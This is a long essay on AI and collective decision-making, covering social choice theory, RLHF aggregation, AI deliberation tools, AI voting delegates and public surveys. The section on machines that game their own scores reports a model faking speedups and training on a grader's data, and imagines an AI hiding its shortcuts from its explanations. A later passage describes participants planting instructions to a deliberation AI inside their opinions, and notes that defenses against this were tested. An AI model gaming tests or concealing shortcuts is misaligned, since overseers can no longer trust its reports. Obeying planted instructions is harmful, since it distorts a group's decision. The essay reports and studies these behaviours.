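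Once universities adopted detection software, plagiarism fell considerably, but part of the fall came from students who cut their copying to just below the limit. Students who copied more still went into government jobs more often than their classmates, and judges from the cohorts that faced stricter screening made only slightly fewer biased rulings. When courts livestreamed their trials, the difference narrowed between judges who had plagiarized and those who hadn't, so a public audience may restrain judges whom the software failed to screen out.

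### China's reforms of 2026

China's leaders have acknowledged much of this. In February 2026 the Party began a campaign, due to run until July, to teach officials at the county level and above the "correct" view of performance. The state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, as blaming the incorrect view on personal interests, short-sightedness, deception and projects meant to advertise political achievements. Xinhua added that "cold, hard numbers" don't fully define performance, and that the most important standard is whether the people have truly benefited. Xie expected the campaign to influence promotions.

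Zhejiang and several other provinces hinted that they would add measures of people's livelihoods to officials' reviews, according to Asia Society's *China 5* (2026), but GDP targets remained. Lizzi Lee, who wrote that section, expects the change to be hard to enforce because welfare is harder to measure than growth, and factories bring faster, more visible results.

Public benefit is a better standard than growth, but somebody has to decide whether an official has met it. If the same superiors decide, the vaguer standard gives them more room to promote a favorite than a growth figure did. Residents could decide instead, through a vote or through a survey that local leaders don't run, but the campaign as Xinhua described it relies on superiors' assessments.

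New carbon emissions rules, published by the government in April 2026, add more indicators. Bishop (2026), in *Evaluation and Assessment Measures for Carbon Peaking and Carbon Neutrality*, reports that every province will be assessed annually on five control indicators and nine supporting ones. The control indicators are total emissions, emissions per unit of GDP, coal use, oil use and the share of energy from non-fossil sources. A province that misses one control indicator or three supporting ones has 30 days to propose corrections. Senior officials who don't comply face disciplinary interviews, and the assessment results count in their performance reviews.

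MERICS doubts that the rules will change much, partly because provinces draft their own annual plans for the central government to review. It also thinks the national goal is easy. China aims to cut emissions per unit of GDP by 65 percent between 2005 and 2030, and had cut them by 48 percent by 2020. But going from 48 to 65 percent in ten years takes a cut of about 3.9 percent a year, not much slower than the 4.3 percent a year that China managed over the previous fifteen, so provinces still have to make an effort.

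Overstating GDP also lowers a province's reported emissions per unit of GDP, so the province looks greener as well as richer. Measures of total emissions and coal use avoid this problem because they aren't divided by GDP, but they are useful only if local officials can't tamper with the readings.

### Machines that game their own scores

Software such as Diella has no career to advance, but an AI trained with rewards for high scores can still learn to raise the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

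*Reward Hacking*, an online summary, describes how Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) presented in April as the company's most capable model, gamed two tests of its ability to do AI research. The first test timed training code that the model was supposed to speed up. The model moved the computation outside the timed part of the program, so the code seemed faster than it was. In the second test, the model had to build a forecasting system. It found the data that the grader would use to check the forecasts and trained the system on them. Hospitals used much the same trick as in the first test when they kept patients in ambulances until it was safe to start timing their waits.

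The town could face the same problem if it rewarded an AI for low lead readings. The AI might learn to recommend testing the newest houses, where the pipes contain no lead, and every reading would be accurate. Asking it to explain its choices might not reveal the shortcut. If its developers penalized it for admitting to shortcuts, it could learn to leave them out of its explanations, much as a city that reports its own pollution can learn to submit a lower figure. The town would do better to choose the houses by lottery, publish the results street by street, and let residents demand tests of their own taps.

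## What makes a way of combining people's values legitimate?

If the town did without scores and told its AI to do what residents want, the instruction would be incomplete, because residents want different things. Somebody would have to add a rule for combining their wishes, and the choice of rule can decide the outcome.

Suppose 100 residents rank three plans for the lead pipes. Plan A replaces them over twenty years and keeps bills low. Plan B takes ten years. Plan C replaces them all now and raises bills the most. Forty residents rank the plans A, B, C; 35 rank them C, B, A; and 25 rank them B, C, A.

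| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality: the plan with the most first choices wins | A 40, C 35, B 25 | A |
| Two rounds: the top two plans go to a runoff | C 60, A 40 | C |
| Head to head: the plan that beats each of the others in a pair wins | B beats A 60–40 and C 65–35 | B |

Plurality picks A, the first choice of the largest group but the last choice of the other 60 residents. The runoff guarantees the winner a majority in the final round, but it picks C after eliminating B, which 65 residents prefer to C. The head-to-head rule picks B, which a majority prefers to each of the other plans, but only 25 residents rank B first. An AI that knew all 100 rankings would still not know which plan to choose, because the three rules pick different plans.

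Voting on the rule doesn't help if residents already know the rankings. Each group will rank the rules by the plans they elect, so the 40 who want A will put plurality first, head-to-head second and the runoff third. A plurality vote on the rules then chooses plurality, a runoff chooses the runoff, and a head-to-head vote chooses head-to-head. Residents would do better to agree on a rule before anyone knows the rankings and keep it for many decisions, so that nobody can tell whom it will favor.

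### Arrow's theorem

Could a cleverer rule avoid the problem? In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, in one important sense, it could not. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out the conditions that Arrow placed on a rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking. In plain words:

1. The rule works whatever rankings people submit.
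2. It ranks all the options without going in circles, so a group that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. If everyone prefers A to B, the group does too.
4. Whether the group prefers A to B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of C.

When there are at least three options, only a dictatorship meets all four conditions, meaning that one person's preference between any two options always becomes the group's, even if everyone else disagrees.

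Plurality voting violates the fourth condition. If the council strikes B off the ballot, C beats A by 60 to 40, although nobody has changed their mind about A or C. Whoever draws up the list of plans, which could be an AI, can therefore change the winner. Head-to-head voting satisfies the fourth condition but can violate the second. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues with 23 voters, 12 prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C and 15 prefer C to A, so each option loses to another. Three well-known voting methods pick three different winners from the same ballots.

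Arrow's theorem does not rule out fair voting, since majority voting between two options meets all his conditions. Head-to-head voting also avoids circles when the options lie along a line and people prefer plans closer to their favorite. The 100 residents' preferences fit this pattern, since none of them ranks the ten-year plan last. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that in other disputes, a group that wants to avoid rule by one person or a small clique has to relax the fourth condition and let its choice between A and B depend partly on views about C. Many reasonable methods do this, and Arrow's theorem gives no reason to prefer one of them.

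The theorem also covers only rankings, which don't show how strongly people feel. Some of the 40 may want the slow plan because they would lose their homes if their bills rose, but their ballots look the same as those of neighbors who mildly prefer it. Ratings would show the difference, but people can exaggerate them. Conitzer and colleagues imagine two evaluators who rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third who thinks it deserves a 3. The average is 5, but the third evaluator can lower it to 4 by reporting a 0. Using the median removes that incentive, because it is 6 either way. But the median also ignores how much the third evaluator dislikes the answer, which is the kind of information the town wanted from ratings.

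### Majorities that contradict themselves

Majority voting can also go wrong on a series of connected yes-or-no questions. Suppose three council members answer these:

| | Is the water unsafe? | If it is unsafe, should the town replace every pipe now? | Should the town replace every pipe now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
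| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule that treats all members and all questions alike can avoid such contradictions in every case. The council could vote only on the first two questions and deduce the third answer, which would lead it to replace the pipes, or it could vote only on the third and decide not to replace them.

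An AI that learned the majority's answer to each question separately would tell residents that their water is unsafe, that unsafe water calls for new pipes now, and that the town should wait. Anyone who wanted to appeal would have no coherent reasoning to challenge. Revel and Pénigaud, drawing on Pettit's work, argue that citizens need a state that keeps a consistent view of itself, so that they know where they stand. Revel and Pénigaud doubt that language models can keep such a view.

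### The rule inside a chatbot's training

Companies that build chatbots already combine many people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers fit a scoring model to these comparisons and train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Conitzer and colleagues point out that this method assumes a single true score behind everyone's judgments, so it treats real disagreement as noise.

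The method still contains a voting rule, though nobody chose it as one. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that the standard way of fitting the scores ranks answers as the Borda count would, which gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above another. In the pipe example, B gets 125 points (60 for beating A and 65 for beating C), C gets 95 and A gets 80. The scoring model produces the same order if people compare every pair equally often, because fitting it makes each answer's predicted number of wins match its actual number.

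Adding a near-copy of an option, which social choice theorists call a clone, can change the winner of a Borda count. Suppose someone adds plan D, identical to C except that work starts on a different street, and everyone ranks it just below C. The 40 now rank A, B, C, D, the 35 rank C, D, B, A, and the 25 rank B, C, D, A. C gets 195 points and B gets 190, so C wins, although nobody has changed their mind about the original plans. Clones are rare in elections but common among chatbot answers, because a model often gives nearly the same answer several times.

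Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the rule for combining people's judgments openly, with the help of social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual views. A jury could rank each set of answers, and developers could combine the rankings by a published rule before training begins. Or a model could learn to predict how each kind of person would rate an answer, and developers could combine the predicted ratings of a representative sample. In the most radical version, the AI would hold a vote among these simulated people every time someone asked it a question. Developers have often hired judges through online platforms for casual work. Conitzer and colleagues suggest electing them or choosing them the way citizens' assemblies choose their members.

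Combining people's values in AI training is difficult in practice because a model has countless possible settings. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that, under simplifying assumptions about preferences, finding the settings that maximize total welfare becomes a standard optimization problem. Developers can also build in other aims. The paper tests this approach on real people's preferences about kidney allocation, food charity, chatbot answers and trolley problems. The approach makes it easier to carry out whichever aim the developers pick, but somebody still has to choose between, say, the greatest total benefit and the greatest benefit to the worst off.

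Other replies question whether an AI should aim to combine preferences at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that an AI should instead meet the standards of its role. When evaluators mark an answer as harmless, they are applying a standard, not reporting what they want. This argument fits the part of the water AI's job that resembles a chemist's, since a good chemist reports the lead a test finds regardless of what residents would prefer. It fits price setting much less well, because residents disagree about what a good price setter would do.

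Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, would rather focus on holding AI accountable to the people it affects than on involving people in its training. They observe that people usually have good reason to accept the decisions of unelected public health officials, because elected bodies indirectly oversee these officials, who can also give reasons that others can challenge. This seems right about single decisions, but an official's reasons rest on aims that somebody set, and a resident who objects to those aims needs a way to challenge them too.

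### Experts or everyone affected

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Andre Steingrüber and Kevin Baum reply that Schuster and Kilov confuse the problem of getting values into a machine with the problem of deciding whose judgments to use. RLHF is a technique for the first, and it works whether the judgments come from moral philosophers or from the public. The distinction is useful, but the clone example suggests that the two problems aren't fully separate, since the technique also affects which values win.

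Steingrüber and Baum start from the disagreement among reasonable people about which reasons should guide an AI, how much each one weighs, and whether such questions have correct answers. If everyone knew the right values, whoever built them into an AI could justify doing so by showing that they were right. Nobody can show this, and Steingrüber and Baum call the resulting problem a justificatory gap. Defenders of democratic approaches hope to fill it with a political justification, arguing that an AI's values bind people because everyone affected had a say in them.

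Legitimacy matters most where an AI limits what people can do. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an assistant that refuses to buy meat. The assistant doesn't order its user to do anything, but the people who chose its values may be coercing the user through it, much as an abusive partner can coerce someone by controlling a bank account. A user who can easily shop another way avoids this, but residents can't switch to another water authority if theirs uses an AI that restricts them.

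To show on these grounds that the public should set an AI's values, democrats have to defend four claims: the values can coerce people, this coercion would be unjustified, a democratic process could justify it, and experts could not prevent the coercion. Steingrüber and Baum find problems with all four. For example, democrats are unsure about morality in general but sure that coercion needs a justification. People can be more certain of some moral claims than of others, but democrats have to explain why they are more certain of this one. Steingrüber and Baum also object that people could reject the rules of the democratic process itself. This objection is hard to escape, as the three rules that elect themselves show. Democrats who appeal to the jury theorem also have to explain why a panel of experts could not appeal to it.

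Experts may have biases that disadvantage some groups, and they can't prove that their values are right. They can reply that they will allow for their uncertainty about which moral theory is true. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose doing this by weighting each theory by how likely it is. Suppose experts give a 60 percent chance to a theory that rates the twenty-year plan 10 and immediate replacement 6, and a 40 percent chance to one that rates them 0 and 8. The twenty-year plan gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and immediate replacement gets 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.8, so immediate replacement wins even though the more likely theory favors the twenty-year plan. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, but somebody has to choose the 60 percent and put both theories on one scale, and a resident who rejects those numbers has little reason to accept the result.

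Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be enough alone. They favor a hybrid for at least some uses, along with safeguards against any one AI becoming unavoidable. Experts could handle some questions and the public others. They could also divide the work on a single question, which involves finding the relevant reasons, weighing them and combining them into a verdict. For the pipes, doctors and engineers could list the effects of each plan, including any that residents had missed. Residents could decide how much each effect matters, and a published formula could combine the weighted effects into a verdict. Steingrüber and Baum leave open how to divide the work in general, which is the hardest part. Leaving an effect off the list has the same result as giving it a weight of zero, so residents need to be able to add to the list too.

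Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, base legitimacy on the process instead of on who takes part. They reject two common targets for AI: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They think both give too little guidance when an AI affects several parties. For example, if every street asks the water AI to repair its pipes first, it cannot follow everyone's intentions, and helping one street delays the others. They also think neither target is properly justified to the people whom the AI affects, who may hold different values. They propose that an AI should follow principles that come out of a fair process. In the town, such a process might produce the principle that homes with small children come first, which would tell the AI what to do and give residents of other streets a reason to wait.

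Steingrüber and Baum's question about rules applies here too, because people also disagree about which processes are fair. Gabriel and Keeling's account still improves on asking whose values are true, since people who will never agree about morality may agree on a procedure.

### What the losing side could accept

A good test of a procedure is whether the people who lose have reason to accept the result. The conditions these writers propose can be summarized as inclusion, equal weight, public reasons, and the chance to contest and revise decisions.

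Inclusion means that the rule counts everyone it affects. Lead does the most harm to small children, who can't rank plans, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated representatives could speak for people in that position. Equal weight means that swapping two people's ballots would not change the result. Conitzer and colleagues note that AI developers might want to give experienced evaluators more weight. That is reasonable for judging whether an answer about chemistry is correct, but in deciding how much to pay for safer water, it would give some people extra votes, as Mill proposed.

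Public reasons are reasons for a decision, and for the rule behind it, that people on the losing side can examine. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that a procedure for settling conflicts should be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. Majority voting meets this standard if a constitution protects basic rights and permanent minorities. A language model that reads everyone's opinions and writes a verdict does not, and someone could also tamper with it. If a town votes 60 to 40 for plan B over plan A, the 40 residents who lose can check the count. If a model had picked B as the town's will, they would have to trust its output.

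People have to be able to contest the rule for combining their values as well as the result. Residents should be able to object that the council left a plan off the list, since that alone can change the winner. The chance to revise matters because people change their minds and learn from results. Revel and Pénigaud argue that a people has no single will to discover, so any account of what the public wants is provisional and the public has to be able to question it again later.

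These conditions do not protect a group that loses every time. If the poorest streets are always among the 40, an equal vote and a clear count will not help their residents much. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, suggests aligning AI with human rights, which people from many moral traditions may be able to endorse for their own reasons. Rights could guarantee every household enough safe water to live on, whichever plan wins, but they would not settle the choice between a ten-year plan and a twenty-year one.

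### Predicting a choice and making one

Suppose an AI could predict how every resident would rank the plans. The town could then skip the vote.

There is a reasonable case for predicting people's votes instead of holding a ballot. Predictions can include the many people who don't vote. An article from IE University describes proposals to use the data that people leave on social media, maps and payment apps, which supporters consider richer and more current than votes. Politicians often represent voters badly, and Lazar and Manuali concede that an AI might do it more faithfully, with less effort for citizens. Doctors already act on predictions when a patient is unconscious, by asking relatives what the patient would have wanted. And if a prediction matches how people would have voted, the decision is the same either way.

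Language models are getting better at predicting people's answers. Revel and Pénigaud cite a 2024 experiment in which models read long interviews with people and then reproduced their answers 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again. But the predictions also have to be equally accurate for different groups. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that models predicted the policy preferences of Brazilian participants more accurately when the participants were younger, liberal or more educated.

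If an AI predicts some groups' votes less accurately than others', the effect is like giving those groups less of a vote. Suppose a town has two equal-sized groups and decides a plan by majority vote. In the first group, 40 percent support the plan, and the AI predicts each person's vote correctly 90 percent of the time. In the second, 62 percent support it, and the AI is right 70 percent of the time. True support is 51 percent, so the plan should pass. But if errors are equally likely in both directions, the AI predicts 42 percent support in the first group and 54.8 percent in the second, or 48.4 percent overall, and the plan fails. These errors pull each group's predicted support toward 50 percent, so the group the AI predicts less accurately loses more of its influence.

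*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) tested AI stand-ins for people who abstain and found that voting methods designed to be fairer than the standard majority rule were less sensitive to the AI's mistakes. The paper still describes people's own participation as irreplaceable.

Better models may eliminate prediction errors, so an objection to relying on predictions has to hold even if they are perfect. A bank may be certain that a customer will renew a mortgage, but the new terms don't bind the customer until they sign. Similarly, a vote shows what residents want and also authorizes the council to raise their bills. Doctors ask relatives what a patient would want only because the patient cannot answer, but most residents can answer for themselves.

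A perfect prediction of each resident's ranking would also leave the town with the same three winners. The forecaster would have to assume a voting rule and a list of plans, so it would be predicting the outcome of one election that somebody had designed. Revel and Pénigaud also warn that if a system could claim to embody exactly what the people want, its critics would seem to be opposing their own will, and people would find it hard to contest or change its decisions.

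Lazar and Manuali object that predictions drawn from an earlier survey treat preferences as fixed, whereas arguing with opponents can change them and make a compromise possible. A resident who wanted the cheapest plan might change their mind after meeting a neighbor whose child has lead poisoning. An AI might predict that change, but the two neighbors would never have had the conversation. The objection is weaker for people who would never have joined the debate, and most votes involve many such people.

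Some proposals let residents control how their votes are cast. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* describes AI agents that could each vote for the citizen who controls it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* expects such agents first to advise people and perhaps later to vote. A resident who sets up an agent, sees how it will vote and can change the vote before it counts has delegated a choice, much as people authorize a friend to vote for them at a club meeting. That delegation is missing if the resident was given the agent automatically and never opened it, even if it votes exactly as they would have.

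A council can use predictions without either kind of agent. Before it settles the list of plans, it could ask an AI which streets' residents are likely to object and why, and then ask those residents themselves.

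## Can AI help a public decide, and do people accept the result?

When a council uses AI to predict which residents will object, people still make the decision. Researchers have tried more ambitious uses. They have had AI systems design rules for people to vote on, draft statements for divided groups, and represent absent people. They have mostly measured whether participants liked or trusted the results, which is easier to find out than whether anyone had the authority to impose them.

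### A sharing rule designed to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used an AI to design a rule for sharing money. Groups of four played an online game for real money. In each of ten rounds, players received coins, often ten for one player and fewer for the other three, and chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 percent, and a rule divided it among the players.

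Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins, while the other three put in all 2 of theirs. The fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6, and equal shares give each player 4.4. A libertarian rule, which pays people in proportion to what they put in, gives the rich player 8 and the others 3.2 each. A liberal egalitarian rule, which pays people according to the fraction of their own coins they put in, gives the rich player 2.5 and the others 5 each. Under equal shares, players put in less and less, because a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin contributed. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player has little reason to contribute.

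Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how earlier players contributed and voted. They then trained an AI to design the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. Finally, new groups of people played under the AI's rule and a rival rule, and voted for the one they wanted to play under again.

| Rival to the AI's rule | Share of players who chose the AI's rule |
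|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| Libertarian rule | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian rule | 54.5% |
| Rule from an AI trained on selfish simulated players | 57.2% |
| Human referees, who earned £2 for each vote | 63.3% |

The winning rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one but paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. Its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule disappeared when starting wealth was most unequal, where it won 47.4 percent of the vote, too close to half to show which rule players preferred.

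Since three of the four players were usually poor, an AI could try to win votes by taking from the fourth. The AI trained on selfish players did this. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, including the poor players. So the rich player was protected more by being free to keep the coins than by the vote. A household can't withhold its water bill in the same way, so an AI that maximized votes on water prices might well win a majority by overcharging a few streets.

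### Drafting what a group can agree on

Google DeepMind, where most of Koster's team worked, later tried a similar approach with text. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues presented the "Habermas machine", named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who tied legitimacy to open discussion. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a question. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft. Members then criticize the leading statement, and the machine revises it.

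*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the experiments took place in April and May 2023 with 5,734 UK residents, who rated the machine's statements above those of human mediators for clarity and fairness, among other qualities. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56 percent preferred the machine's statements. That is a modest lead, but the machine ran on Chinchilla, a model now several generations old. The machine's developers care more about scale than about beating human mediators, who cannot serve thousands of groups at once.

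*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up to the experiments, reports that groups were also less divided after using the machine. The first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to how many people held them, but the revised drafts gave minority views more weight than that. Any round of criticism may have this effect, since people who dislike a draft have more to say about it. The extra weight could help the losing side accept a statement, but it departs from counting everyone equally.

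Critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes the scholar Volpe's objection that Habermas never argued that discussion should aim at consensus. Everyone in the town could endorse a statement that water should be safe and affordable, and the council would still not know when to replace the pipes.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this problem. It compared ten ways of using AI to turn a set of opinions into one statement, and scored each for how well it represented the participants and how useful a policymaker would find it. No method came first on both. The results are rough because language models assigned the scores and the comparison covered only ten discussions.

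Participants could also sabotage the process by hiding instructions to the AI inside their written opinions, such as telling it to play up one view or ignore another. The thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* simulates this using data from a 2023 British deliberation experiment, and tests defenses such as software that detects the instructions. Ordinary ballots don't need this defense, because voters can't make a ballot count twice by writing something on it.

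### Public principles for a model

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried to involve the public earlier, during a model's training. Anthropic trains its models partly on a list of principles that it calls a constitution. In an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans proposed principles on Polis, an online platform, and voted on one another's proposals. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own.

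The researchers then trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's. The two performed about equally well on language and math, and the public's version showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle about respecting the rights of disabled people, taken from this experiment, to the model's constitution. Participants proposed the principles, but the company merged similar proposals and chose which to adopt.

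Generative social choice aims to preserve disagreement instead of reducing it to one text. It combines language models, which can write new options, with voting theory, which can guarantee that the selection is fair. Low and colleagues cite work by Fish and colleagues (2025) on choosing a set of statements that represents people's opinions in proportion to their numbers. If the town wanted five statements from 100 residents, any 20 residents who strongly share a view should roughly expect one that represents it. Residents of the poorest streets could then keep their own statement even if they were always outvoted.

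This approach still relies on prediction, because nobody can ask every resident about every sentence a model might write. Revel and Pénigaud note that language models in such systems both write the candidate statements and estimate how each person would rate them. If the model misjudges how people in the poorest streets would rate the statements, the guarantee of a statement that represents them is much weaker.

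### A delegate for every citizen

Some proposals would have an AI vote for each person. In *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (December 2023), Schneier presents an argument he developed with the AI researcher Tantum Collins. In information theory, a channel is lossy if it loses part of the message. A restaurant menu is lossy because diners with complicated tastes must pick from a few dozen dishes. An election loses more, because voters must fit their views on everything into a choice between a few parties. Schneier imagines a device that knows its owner's views and votes on many issues, large and small. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, similarly proposes giving each citizen an AI agent that votes on every bill.

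Schneier admits that the plan raises serious privacy concerns, that people still need to deliberate with one another, and that today's democracies have no clear path to such a system.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* gives some idea of how much information about voters' preferences elections miss. During Brazil's 2022 presidential campaign, 267 volunteers compared pairs of proposals from the programs of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. When left-wing participants chose between one of Lula's proposals and one that wasn't his, predicting that they would always side with Lula was right 71 percent of the time. Language models trained on other participants' choices were right at least 80 percent of the time, so voters' views seem to be more complicated than their party allegiance.

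A delegate that votes on every issue also has to predict its owner's choices correctly. The best model correctly predicted 77 percent of all choices for people whose answers it had never seen, compared with 50 percent for guessing. At that rate, a delegate casting 50 votes a year would get about 12 wrong. The model was given only basic facts about each person, such as age, education and political leaning, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

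*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) reviews research in which models predicted majority groups better than minorities and sometimes caricatured the groups they imitated. Models with more context about each individual were more accurate and less biased. Still, in *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an AI interviewed people for 45 minutes and then predicted their positions on three policies with only 82 percent accuracy on average, even though the interviews had asked about those policies.

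Models are better at estimating what a whole group wants than what each person wants. In the Brazilian data, the choices of a random 5 percent of participants, about 13 people, explained roughly 30 percent of the variation in how popular the proposals were among all 267. Adding a model's predictions for other participants raised this to about 75 percent. A council that wants to know which proposals are popular can tolerate mistakes about individuals, as long as they don't all lean the same way. But when a delegate votes on a resident's behalf, a mistake means the resident's vote goes to a plan they didn't want.

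### Delegates in use

By May 2026 people were using AI delegates, though only for discussion. On Habermolt, a public website run by Low and colleagues, an agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views, and joins discussions while they are away. The agents write opinions, propose joint statements and rank them, and a voting method picks the winner. Users can edit or withdraw what their agent wrote, and a weekly email shows them the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. The site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, or about 15 per agent.

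Opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.75, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.65 for those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase. Longer notes on a user did not make the agent's opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and similar wording can hide different views. But Low and colleagues suspect that agents give the model's default answer instead of using what they know about the user. If so, a vote among thousands of such delegates would partly count one model's opinion thousands of times.

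The instructions given to an AI representative can also affect how it votes. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) had a model vote on policy proposals on behalf of people described in short biographies. Some votes changed when the model acted as a trustee, looking after the person's long-term interests, instead of as a delegate, following the person's wishes. In the town, a trustee might vote to replace every pipe now for a resident who had said the bill was too high. Political theorists have long argued about which role a representative should take, and the company that writes the instructions would decide this for all its users.

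Supervising a delegate also takes time. Lechterman warns that direct democracy, automated or not, may favor citizens with more education, leisure or motivation. Those citizens would probably be the ones reading the weekly email.

### Would people let a machine govern?

Lechterman cites a 2021 survey, conducted before ChatGPT was released, in which about half of Europeans supported replacing some politicians with AI. Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021) reports that IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving the seats to an AI. Proto Thema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms survey shows* reports support of 66 percent in Spain, 59 percent in Italy and 56 percent in Estonia, but majority opposition in Germany (54 percent) and the Netherlands (56 percent).

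If the sample was split evenly among the countries, each had about 250 respondents and a margin of error of about six points, so opinion in Estonia, Germany and the Netherlands could have been evenly divided. The wording of the question matters even more. Two years earlier, IE University's *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019) reported much lower support, about 25%, for a question about important national decisions. Giving AI a few unpopular politicians' seats probably sounds less drastic than letting it make those decisions.

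*Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) reports a later survey, from November 2024, that asked people in Britain and Japan how much they supported two uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 5. Using AI to help members of parliament make better decisions scored 2.12 in Britain and 2.48 in Japan. Letting AI or robots decide in politicians' place scored 1.40 and 2.21. Nearly four in five British respondents gave the second idea the lowest score.

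Oscar Jonsson of IE University linked the 2021 result to a long decline in people's belief in democracy. Pickering and colleagues' findings fit this explanation poorly, because Japanese respondents who trusted their government were more open to both uses of AI, and British respondents who trusted theirs were more open to AI as a helper. Distrust of politicians may lead some people to want AI instead, but on this evidence it more often goes with distrust of AI as well.

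The newest survey found for this report, by the Collective Intelligence Project, questioned 1,103 people in 69 countries. Asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 49.7 percent chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide, and only 3.7 percent chose an AI that decides for them. Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than people, 65.8 percent said it should never set the rules everyone lives under. Many agreed that people should decide because they, unlike the AI, are the ones affected. This resembles the objections to AI rule that would hold even if the AI were always right.

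The survey is not representative of any country. Respondents were mostly young, urban and online, and the organization that ran it campaigns for public participation. Only 8.4 percent wanted another person to decide for them, although that is how representative government works, so the answers seem to describe what people would ideally prefer more than what they would tolerate.

Still, answers to the Collective Intelligence Project's surveys depend heavily on the question. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* (2025) reports that 58 percent trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. In the newest round, 36.6 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions than those representatives. A person can hold both views and still be among the 96 percent who would not choose to let an AI decide.

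### When the decision goes against you

Experiments can show what changes people's reactions to government AI, whereas surveys measure opinions about hypothetical governments. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) found that even a favorable description of government AI lowered people's sense of control, although it also had benefits such as greater trust. Pickering and colleagues describe a British experiment by Horvath and others (2023) in which support for AI in public services rose when the system was accurate and transparent and people could easily appeal, and fell when private companies were involved.

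A harder test is whether people accept a decision they dislike, which political scientists call losers' consent. Fulay and colleagues tested whether AI could strengthen it by randomly assigning 181 people in the United States to four groups. Two groups first talked to the AI interviewer. Everyone then voted on three proposals, such as a $30 minimum wage. One group that had done the interview and one that had not could also explore a chart that placed participants by their predicted support and played clips of them describing their experiences. Everyone then learned the outcome, which always went against them.

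People who saw the chart trusted the decision more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and understood it better, by 0.77. They were also more willing to comply and more likely to feel that their input mattered, but those effects were smaller and less certain. Their views on the policies barely changed, so they did not trust the decision more simply because they had come to agree with the other side.

The interview alone made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations. That could matter to governments, since OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that only 31 percent of people think people like them have a say in what government does. But among those interviewed, the chart raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so reacted more strongly to losing. If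 so, a process that asks little of people could score better on trust than one that takes their views seriously.

The researchers staged every result, ignoring the votes and choosing which profiles to show so that the chart's average matched the announced outcome. This was a sensible design, because people judge fairness most carefully when they lose. But it means that the chart raised trust in a vote in which no ballots counted. One participant who had seen the chart was glad that "my vote counted just as much as everyone else", although no one's vote had affected the result. Another, who had not seen it, correctly suspected that the process was "rigged".

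### Agreement, trust and authority

A government could use the same kind of chart honestly, to explain a real vote. Participants' trust doesn't show whether a chart is being used this way, so the four tests of authorization have to be applied to the procedure itself.

| System | What researchers measured | Who set the aims | Equal say | Contesting and removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI sharing rule | Votes between two rules | Researchers, who told the AI to win votes | One vote each | Players could reject the rule for a rival that researchers had picked |
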